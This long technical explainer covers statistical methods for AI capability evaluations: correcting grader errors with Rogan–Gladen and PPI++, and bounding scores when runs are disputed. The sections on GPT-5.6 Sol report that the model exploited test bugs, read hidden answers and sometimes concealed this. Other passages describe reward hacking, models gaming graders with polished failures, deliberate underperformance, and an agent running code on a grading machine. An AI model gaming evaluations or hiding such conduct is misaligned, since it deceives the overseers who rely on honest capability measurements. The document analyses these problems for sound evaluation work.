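Once people have labelled enough runs to measure how often a grader errs, an evaluator can estimate the true pass rate from the recorded one. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

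The estimator takes the formula that turns a true success rate into a recorded one and solves it for the true rate:

θ̂ = ( p̂ + Sp − 1 ) / J,  with J = Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J).

In the running example, J is 0.75 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.73. The formula subtracts 2 points from the recorded 30% and divides the remaining 28% by 0.73, which gives 38.4%.

If the developer knows both error rates exactly, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the sampling of tasks and attempts. Dividing by J increases the standard error from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and the interval becomes about 30% to 47%. The developer's 40% threshold is above the uncorrected interval of 24% to 36% but inside the corrected one.

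In practice, the error rates come from a calibration set, a collection of runs that both people and the grader have marked. With n graded runs, m₁ known successes and m₀ known failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ̂² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

Each term is the variance of one measured proportion times the square of its effect on the corrected rate. A one-point error in the recorded rate moves the corrected rate by 1/J, or 1.37 points. A one-point error in the specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J, or 0.84 points, because specificity matters only for the runs that truly failed. A one-point error in the sensitivity moves it by θ/J, or 0.53 points, in the opposite direction. All three effects have J in the denominator, so the variance grows as 1/J².

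Suppose the grader's error rates are estimated from 100 successes and 100 failures that people labelled in earlier runs. The interval then widens to about 28% to 48%. The 200 graded runs in the evaluation contribute 75% of the variance, the sensitivity estimate 20% and the specificity estimate 5%. With 1,000 tasks the interval would narrow to 32% to 45%, but even with an unlimited number it would be 33% to 43%, because the error rates would still be estimated from only 200 labelled runs.

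A poor grader makes the correction nearly useless. With a J of 0.3 and a recorded rate of 30%, the interval from 200 runs would extend 21 points either way even if the developer knew the error rates exactly. At a J of zero, the grader passes failed runs at the same rate as successful ones, so its verdicts give no information about the true rate.

The formula can return a negative estimate when successes are rare. If the grader passes three of the 200 runs, the estimate is −0.7%, because even a system with no successes would get four false passes on average. At a true rate of 1%, uncertainty about the grader's specificity accounts for more than half of the estimate's variance, so most of the labeled runs used to measure the grader's error rates should be known failures.

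### Whether to correct the grader or replace it

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated evaluations scored by a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true success rates, each with 1,000 graded runs and 200 calibration runs. The 95% interval that ignored the grader's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

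Lee and colleagues use a version of the formula that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves coverage in small samples. In the running example, it gives an interval of 28% to 49%. They also tried it on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and the human votes as the truth. Coverage was between 95% and 99% for the six models they tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

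A developer who can get 200 human labels could more simply have people grade the 200 evaluation runs. If their grades are correct, the interval is about 32% to 45%, narrower than the 28% to 48% from using the same number of labels for calibration. Correcting for the grader's errors is therefore worthwhile only if the labels already exist or the machine-graded runs far outnumber the labelled ones.

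Even with unlimited machine-graded runs, a corrected machine score has lower variance than human grading with the same number of labels only if the grader is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derived the condition. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% (a J of 0.71) for the corrected score to have lower variance at even one success rate. None of the seven language models they tested as graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers. The grader in the running example would also meet it because its specificity is high.

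### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the runs being evaluated and subtracts the grader's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate. The evaluator then adds this difference to the grader's pass rate on the other runs.

Suppose experts label a random 100 of the developer's 200 runs and find 40 successes. The grader had passed 32 of those runs, and it passed 28 of the other 100. Its pass rate was 8 percentage points too low on the labelled runs, so the corrected estimate is 28% + 8% = 36%.

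PPI++ is a refinement that lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the grader:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ ( p̂_rest − p̂_labelled ),

where ȳ is the success rate according to the people. The calculation starts from their 40%. The grader passed 4 points fewer runs in the unlabelled half, which suggests that the labelled half contained slightly more successes than usual. The weight λ determines how much of those 4 points to subtract. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to the basic method, and at λ = 0 it uses the human labels alone. With n unlabelled and m labelled runs, the weight that minimises the variance is

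λ* = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [ p(1 − p) ].

Here λ* is 0.41, and the estimate is 40% − 1.6% = 38.4%. The formula doesn't divide by J, and the weight shrinks to zero as J does, so a useless grader does little harm and the estimate relies on the human sample.

A related estimator comes from the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For pass-or-fail grades, the evaluator first uses the labelled runs to find the share of true successes among recorded passes and among recorded failures, which are about 96% and 14% in the running example. The evaluator then gives every run the share for its grade and averages: 0.30 × 96% + 0.70 × 14%, which is again 38.4% when the shares are not rounded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI++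 with the best λ matches this estimator in large samples for pass-or-fail grades. For grades on a scale, the influence-function estimator can be more precise.

The table compares the options in the running example. All the corrected intervals are centred on 38.4% and assume independent tasks and correct human labels.

| Human labels | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | No correction | 24% to 36% |
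| None, error rates known exactly | Rogan–Gladen | 30% to 47% |
| 100 successes and 100 failures from earlier runs | Rogan–Gladen | 28% to 48% |
| Random 100 of the 200 runs | Rogan–Gladen on the other 100 | 24% to 53% |
| Random 100 of the 200 runs | Labels alone | 29% to 48% |
| Random 100 of the 200 runs | PPI++ | 30% to 46% |
| All 200 runs | Labels alone | 32% to 45% |

With the same 100 labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval is almost twice as wide as the PPI++ interval, because the Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and does not use their direct evidence about the success rate.

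Chen and colleagues proved that even the basic form of prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using people's votes on a random 10% as labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. For three of the six combinations of grader and pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true value 0% of the time. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time for all six combinations and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

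The graders in that comparison were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would by themselves give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the machine grades seem to have added nothing, although PPI++ did protect the result from a bad grader.

### What each method needs from its labels

PPI++ requires labels for a random sample of runs from the system under test. The failures that METR's staff read for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can't be used, because reviewers picked those runs for looking suspicious. The evaluator may label recorded passes at a higher rate than recorded failures, which helps when passes are rare. The evaluator must then use the known chance of drawing each run to weight its label.

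Rogan–Gladen needs only the two error rates, so in principle a developer can measure them once and apply them to every later system. The correction in prediction-powered inference can't be reused this way. Suppose the developer calibrated on an older model with a true success rate of 10%, which the grader would have recorded as 9.3%. Adding that 0.7-point correction to the new model's recorded 30% gives 30.7%, far below the true 38.4% that Rogan–Gladen recovers, even though the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models.

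Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation that held the true rate in the test at 50% and varied it in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while the basic prediction-powered estimate did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the method it proposes, which translates judge scores into expected human scores. When the share of correct answers shifted, that method's average bias reached 14 points in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed below 0.7 points.

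Reusing one set of labels across models can save a lot of money. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score, and the ratio must be far higher when a security specialist has to read a long cyber run. For five successive models, PPI++ would need 500 labels, 100 for each model, while Rogan–Gladen would need a single set of 200. But the saving depends on the grader having the same error rates on all five models.

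### Borrowed error rates and a confident wrong answer

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a grader's error rates differ between two systems. In the first test, a simulation, system B was truly 5 points better than system A. In one series, Fiedler kept the difference in J between the systems (ΔJ) at 0.05 and lowered J. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates had too little coverage even at moderate J, and its coverage worsened as J fell. In the other series, J for system A was 0.3 and ΔJ rose from zero to 0.3. At the top of that range, the shared correction had larger bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected scores. PPI++, with separate labels for each system, kept coverage near 95% in the first series and was comparatively stable in the second.

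Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded each answer by reading its reasoning, with the final letter removed, and judging whether it led to the right choice. The true labels came from the answer key, so they involved no human grading error. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

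The shared version of Rogan–Gladen used the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model with labels and Gemma 3 were a new model without them. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
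| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared version | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

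In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of questions correctly and Qwen answered 71.8%. The shared correction instead put Gemma 3 33 points behind, and the whole interval had the wrong sign. The grader passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and the grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the shared correction also reversed the ranking, with an estimated difference of −21.8 points.

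The correction made matters worse because it used one set of error rates for both systems. The specificity term then cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the recorded difference divided by J, or roughly −12.7 / 0.38 = −33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can enlarge a misleading difference but never reverse its sign.

In biology, PPI++ estimated a lead in the right direction but about three times too large. Three of its four intervals across the two graders missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the poor graders. Chance probably contributed too, since both graders led to almost the same estimate, and with a low J the method relies mainly on the labelled questions, which were a random third of the 717.

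Fiedler proposes checking J and ΔJ, each with its own interval, for warning signs before trusting a corrected score. In biology the warning was clear, since the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13, excluding zero. There was no clear warning in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models (0.40 and 0.52) and the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead when the models were nearly equal. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

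The recorded difference between two systems can also be accurate when both scores are wrong. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Gemma 3's uncorrected lead of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because both scores were 39 points too high and the errors cancelled. A capability threshold concerns one system's absolute level, so such a cancellation would not help.

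These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, scored by graders that had little information. Error rates would probably vary much less between systems for a test suite that checks exact strings. But the mechanism does not depend on the subject. Neither Fiedler nor the other two papers tested a correction on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### A stronger system and harder tasks

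A developer who tests a new model usually wants to reuse labels from its predecessor. For a single system, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

bias = [ θ ΔSe − (1 − θ) ΔSp ] / J,

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the new system's error rates minus the old ones, and J comes from the old system. Take the successor from the previous section, whose true rate is 48.4% and whose unusual solutions reduce the sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.65. The grader records 32.5%, and the old error rates turn this into 41.7%. The correction removes more than half of the error, but the developer still underestimates the model by 6.6 points.

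The sensitivity can fall in this way even if the grader treats each task the same as before. Suppose it passes 90% of successes on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. If 70% of the old model's successes were on easy tasks, the grader's overall sensitivity was 0.75. A stronger model solves more of the hard tasks, and when half of its successes are on hard tasks, the sensitivity is 0.65. So if the grader's error rate depends on difficulty, calibration data goes out of date as capability rises.

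Using separate error rates for easy and hard tasks solves this problem if the error rates depend only on difficulty. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting within groups and then combining the results, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator with separate error rates for each group. But each group needs its own labels, and there may be no known successes on the hardest tasks until a model can do them. PPI++ avoids the problem because it uses labels from a random sample of the new model's runs, which contains that model's mixture of easy and hard successes.

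Checking whether the error rates have changed takes many labels. If sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.65, the interval for ΔJ would exclude zero only about a third of the time with 100 known successes and 100 known failures from each model. Detecting the fall 80% of the time would take about 360 known successes and 360 known failures from each model. A developer with that many labels for the new model could estimate the grader's error rates from them, and would no longer need the old labels.

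The labelled runs must also cover enough tasks, because test code that wrongly rejects a solution will usually reject it on every attempt. A hundred labelled successes from ten tasks may contain little more information about the grader's sensitivity than ten labels, so a bootstrap should resample whole tasks here too.

### Systems that write to please the grader

Language models used as graders may respond to length, style or confident wording as well as to correctness. A system trained on the verdicts of a similar model could learn to produce these features, whether or not its answers improve. The grader's specificity would then fall for that system alone. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 1%, but its polished failures reduce the specificity from 0.98 to 0.80. The recorded rate is about 21%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 25%, which is more than halfway to the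 threshold.

A system that deliberately performs badly has the opposite effect, but correcting for grader errors does not address it, because the grader would be right to fail those runs.

Fresh labels for the new system correct the bias from answers that look better than they are only if the same features do not mislead the labelers. If a well-written but unworkable laboratory plan convinces both the expert and the scoring model, their verdicts agree and PPI++ cannot correct the error.

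### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Treating the label as the truth is reasonable for a cyber task, where the model either obtained the hidden string or did not, but much harder to defend for a biology protocol that nobody will carry out.

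Human labeling errors distort these estimates more when successes are rare. Suppose experts wrongly approve one in ten unworkable protocols and wrongly reject one in ten workable ones. If 1% of the protocols would truly work, the experts approve 10.8% of them, and PPI++ converges to that figure as labels accumulate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is too low instead. If the same experts label a calibration set with equal numbers of good and bad protocols, their mistakes lower the grader's measured specificity from 0.98 to 0.91. The developer then expects the grader to pass about 9% of bad protocols, but it passes only 2.7% of all protocols, so the corrected estimate is −11%. A clearly negative estimate is a sign that the labels are wrong or that the grader's error rates differ between the calibration set and the evaluation.

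*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human error too. The evaluator must know the experts' sensitivity and specificity, which requires protocols whose outcome is known, for example because a laboratory has tried them. The experts' mistakes must also be independent of the grader's, given the true label. Persuasive writing violates this condition because it can mislead both.

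When experts disagree without such a reference, the choice of expert becomes another source of error. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to evaluate language models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would give different numbers. If one biologist approves 30 of 100 protocols and a second approves 46 of the same 100, the average is 38%, with a standard error of 8 points from the choice of expert alone. As with machine graders, grading more protocols would not reduce this error, and adding experts would only bring the score closer to the average expert opinion.

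A successful correction can hide how poorly a grader distinguishes one answer from another. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model scores with workers' ratings of AI output on occupational tasks. Calibration nearly eliminated the average bias, and estimates that combined a few labels with the model's scores had coverage of 92% to 98%. Yet the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. For the share of answers that workers would accept, a constant that did not use the grader's scores removed the average error about as well as calibration did. An evaluator with such a grader could report a sound average but could not use the grader to identify which biology protocols are dangerous.

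## When it is disputed what counts as a success

A developer can correct a grader's mistakes only if someone knows the right verdicts, and sometimes nobody does because people disagree about what counts as a success. For example, if a model produces the required output by exploiting a flaw in the test, two experts can agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it succeeded. The choice of scoring rule can change a capability estimate far more than sampling error does.

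### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. The estimate of the model's time horizon on METR's suite of software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold.

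| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The interval under the standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates. Its upper end is eight times its lower end, while the highest of the three estimates is at least 23 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

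The two higher estimates are also beyond what the test can reliably measure. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

### What the model could have done honestly

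The developer in the running example has the same problem with the 20 flagged runs, which produced the right output but count as failures under its rule. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the model would complete these tasks with no shortcut available, and set aside the accidental grader errors for now. If h is the share of the 20 flagged runs in which the model would have succeeded honestly, the honest success rate is

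θ = 60/200 + (20/200) × h = 30% + 10% × h.

Scoring the flagged runs as failures gives 30%, which is right if the model would have failed all of them without the shortcut (h = 0). Scoring them as successes gives 40%, which is right if it would have succeeded in all of them (h = 1). Discarding them gives 60 out of 180, or 33%, which is right if it would have succeeded as often in them as in the other runs (h = 1/3).

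The results contain no information about h, because the model never completed those runs honestly.

The value of h depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats only after it gets stuck, h is near zero and the standard rule is nearly right. If it cheats because the shortcut is quicker, it might have solved many of the tasks without cheating. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI said the model tends to overstep its instructions because it is too eager to finish the task and interprets users' requests too permissively. An overeager model might cheat mainly when it is stuck, but one that reads its instructions loosely could cheat on tasks well within its ability.

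METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard rule, rewording a task can therefore change the capability estimate even if the model's skill stays the same.

Discarding the runs also assumes something, that the success rate in the remaining runs reflects the model's honest ability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses games in which a program can check whether an agent has used one of a known set of hacks. It defines the hack-free win rate as the chance of winning given that the agent did not hack, and interprets this as the agent's ability to win honestly. The two can differ widely. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task honestly and cheats whenever its honest attempt fails. Every run without cheating is then a success, so its hack-free win rate is 100%.

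### Why discarding runs removes the long tasks

METR derives the time horizon from a curve that relates success to task length. To find where success falls to 50%, it needs long tasks that the model fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes this as bracketing a model between easy tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

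For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR normally runs each task six times, so the model presumably cheated in every usable run of those tasks. The five tasks of 16 hours or more provide only about 30 runs before any are discarded. Without enough failures at that length, the data hardly limit how long tasks can get before the success curve drops below 50%. The interval therefore reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

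More long tasks would make the estimate less dependent on any one of them. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Such a task has no hidden answer for a model to steal, but the result depends on what the researchers consider useful.

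### METR's judgement without a measurement

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

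The benchmark scores are useful evidence even if the model cheated on those tests as well. Undetected cheating would make the scores too high, so a model with unremarkable scores would be less capable than it looked. This argument fails if OpenAI had already scored cheating as failure, and METR does not say in its summary whether it had. The trend is weaker evidence because it predicts what a typical new model can do, while a dangerous-capability evaluation is partly meant to catch a model that departs from the trend.

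A later result is consistent with METR's judgement. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the test in every run it finished. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been as far ahead of its time as a 270-hour horizon suggests, one might have expected it to succeed at least once. But this was a test of hacking, so it provides little evidence about AI research.

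### Detecting the cheating

Evaluators have to find cheating before they can decide how to score it. METR searches its runs with language models and keywords, and its staff also flag some by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs. This should remove most false alarms, but the reviewers never see cheating in runs that weren't flagged.

Undetected cheating still counts as a pass, so even the strictest rule does not guarantee a lower limit on honest ability. If six of the 60 passes in the running example came from undetected cheating and the model would have failed those tasks without cheating, its honest success rate could be as low as 27%. The upper figure of 40% doesn't depend on detection, because it counts every run whose output the test code accepted.

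It is harder to settle what counts as a success when a model conceals misbehaviour. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did this, and warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in the number of flagged runs could likewise mean either less misbehaviour or better concealment.

Evaluators also have to decide how suspicious a run must be before it no longer counts as a success. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 runs on 20 very long software tasks and, with help from a language model, gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the grader. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, uses the same cut-offs and separately counts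 the exploits that also earned a pass.

Only exploits that earn a pass can inflate a score, since a run that cheats and still fails already counts as a failure. Using the lower cut-off to fail runs can make the score too low. Suppose that in 12 of the 60 passes the model looked briefly at the test files but gained nothing from them. Failing those runs would reduce the score from 30% to 24%, even though the model had solved those tasks itself.

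In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a score misleading only when they have evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Reading a hidden file without using its contents does not meet this standard. They audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (their term for exploiting the scoring) in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut on the same task, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures show how large the effect can be where a shortcut exists, but they do not describe the average benchmark.

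In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a network that was already public and received full marks. They classify the score as misleading because the agent did not search for a solution itself. Someone who only needed a good sorting network would call the run a success. Better detection cannot resolve this dispute, because both sides know what the agent did but disagree about the estimand.

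### Honest skill or any route to the outcome

The main argument for measuring honest skill is that test tasks stand in for real-world work, where the test's flaws don't exist. For example, a company's network doesn't contain a file of expected answers that the model could read.

The argument is especially strong for AI research. A model that makes an experiment look successful by tampering with the measurement has not automated the researchers' work, because the tampering does not make the next AI system any better. Such a model could still waste researchers' time, and it may be dangerous for other reasons.

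If cheating counts as success, a task's length is also no longer a guide to its difficulty. When a model completes a 40-hour task in a few steps because it found the answer, the run is evidence only that it can find answers. The 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore does not mean the model could do 270 hours of a programmer's work.

The objection to the standard rule for measuring honest skill is that it rewards cheating with a lower capability estimate. If two models are equally skilled but one cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, the cheating model gets the lower score and may face weaker safeguards, although it is probably the more worrying of the two. The rule measures how often a model succeeds honestly when it is free to cheat, but a safety decision usually depends on what the model could do if it tried.

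For cyber attacks, there is a good case for counting any route to the outcome as a success, because a real attacker has no reason to follow a test designer's plan. Finding a route that the designers overlooked may be better evidence of skill than following the one they prepared. AISI's simulated network had no planted attack path, so models had no intended route to deviate from. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way in on all 12 attempts.

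Some cheating also demonstrates a dangerous capability. In an earlier version of an *Incident-Arena* task about repairing systems, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. This was evidence that the agent could break into a computer, which a cyber evaluator would want to know, but not that it could do the repair.

But counting any route can also exaggerate the threat. Many shortcuts exist only in the test, and a model that exploits them may be unable to break into a real target. So an evaluator has to ask whether a real attacker would have the same route. Suppose that in eight of the 20 flagged runs the model broke into the practice system through a genuine weakness that the designers had overlooked, and that in the other 12 it exploited the scoring code. For an estimate of the cyber threat, the eight are successes, and the score is at least 34%.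 We can't tell from the other 12 whether the model could have broken in by a route open to an attacker, so the score could be as high as 40%.

For AI research, the developer would probably treat the shortcuts as invalid and ask how well the model would do without them. The same runs can therefore yield two defensible estimates, each relevant to a different threat.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

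A developer who has settled on honest skill still doesn't know h. From the late 1980s onwards, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle such gaps, originally for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest values of the estimand that are consistent with the data, rather than guessing the missing answers. These values are the identification bounds.

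In the running example, h can be anything from 0 to 1, so the honest success rate is between 30% and 40%. The width of this range equals the share of runs in dispute, here 10%. Discarding the flagged runs gives 33%, which is within the range, but the data provide no reason to prefer it to the other values. The upper bound equals the developer's threshold of 40%.

METR's figures of 11.3 and over 270 hours are only rough bounds on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon without cheating. If METR missed some cheating, the true value could be below 11.3 hours. A time horizon also depends on the whole fitted curve, so changing some failures to successes doesn't always raise it.

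Joel Horowitz and Manski extended the method in 1995 to errors that nobody can locate. If a recorded rate is p and at most a share λ of the records are wrong, the true rate lies between

p − λ and p + λ,

within the limits of 0 and 100%. Suppose another evaluator also has a recorded rate of 30% but no list of flagged runs, only an auditor's assurance that at most 5% of the marks misrepresent what the model could do honestly. The bounds are then 25% to 35%.

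Horowitz and Manski also derived narrower bounds, from (p − λ)/(1 − λ) to p/(1 − λ), which assume that errors are unrelated to the true outcome. In this example, they are about 26% to 32%. But that assumption is hard to defend for cheating, which may well be more common on tasks the model cannot do.

### A confidence interval around the bounds

The bounds of 30% and 40% also have sampling error, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.5 points respectively. Extending each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 24% to 47%.

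This is wider than a 95% interval for the true rate needs to be. Guido Imbens and Manski pointed out in 2004 that the true rate is a single number somewhere within the bounds. If it is at the lower bound, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, because the other end is 10 points further away. The developer can therefore allow the full 5% risk of error at each end, instead of dividing it into 2.5% and 2.5%. The interval is

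( L − c × SE_L ) to ( U + c × SE_U ),

where L and U are the estimated bounds, and c is the number that satisfies

Φ( c + (U − L)/SE_max ) − Φ(−c) = 0.95.

Here SE_max is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ is again the share of a normal curve below a given value. In the running example, c is 1.645, and the interval is about 25% to 46%. The procedure has about 95% coverage if the true rate is at either bound, and higher coverage if it is between them.

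The value of c depends on how far apart the bounds are. If only two of 200 runs were disputed, the bounds would be 30% and 31%, and c would be about 1.83. If none were disputed, c would be 1.96, giving the ordinary confidence interval. Always using 1.645 would make the intervals too narrow when few runs are disputed.

With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would be about 28% to 43%. With unlimited tasks, it would still run from 30% to 40%.

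### When the bounds are too wide to use

An evaluator could object that worst-case bounds are useless for a decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they run from about the level of earlier models to far beyond anything METR can measure. The bounds also give equal standing to extreme assumptions that no expert believes, such as that the model would have honestly solved every task it cheated on.

The bounds may still be enough to show whether the model is below the developer's threshold. If the threshold were 50%, the interval of 25% to 46% would show that the model was below it, however one scored the disputed runs. With a threshold of 40%, the model could be on either side. The standard rule's interval of 24% to 36% seems to show that the model is below 40%, but only because the developer has assumed that h is zero.

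Narrower bounds require an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. Manski warned that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. METR's use of the long-term trend can be read this way. METR ruled out the highest values by assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a large departure from earlier models.

A weaker assumption is that the model would have done no better on the flagged runs than on the others. This is plausible if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, and the logs may provide some evidence of that, for example if the model usually made long honest attempts first. Under this assumption, h is at most 1/3, so the bounds narrow to 30% and 33%. With sampling error, the interval is about 25% to 39%, and its upper end is just below the threshold. The decision now depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats because shortcuts are quicker, the assumption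 could be false, and the upper end would return to 46%.

New runs can replace much of the assumption with data. Shao and colleagues measure score inflation partly by rerunning the same task without the shortcut. In the running example, the developer could fix the flaw and repeat the affected tasks. If the model cheats when it is stuck, repeating only the 20 flagged runs would make the score too high, because the model would get a second chance only on runs that were going badly. The developer should instead repeat every task that contained the flaw, including those the model passed or failed honestly, and use only the new results for these tasks.

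Suppose the flaw affected 50 tasks and the model passed 45 of the other 150. On the repaired tasks, it passes 19, fails 29 and finds a new way to cheat on two. The honest success rate is then between 32% and 33%, and the interval with sampling error is about 26% to 39%. This interval is as narrow as the one based on the assumption about why the model cheats, but it doesn't depend on that assumption. It does require that the repair didn't change the tasks' difficulty and that the reviewers caught all the remaining cheating.

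## The statistical model that turns passes into a capability estimate

Evaluators can agree on every pass and failure and still report different capability estimates, because they can fit different statistical models to the results. A plain success rate needs almost no modelling, but a time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so it can change with the choice of curve. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so widely because of a dispute over cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the passes and failures stayed the same, but reasonable changes to the curve gave estimates ranging from about 8 to 12 hours.

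### METR's time-horizon model

METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, and the tasks take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Each task has a human time, t. Where possible, this is the geometric mean of the times of skilled contractors who completed the task. For the other tasks, METR relies on an estimate by a researcher or an outside expert. An AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

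p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β ),

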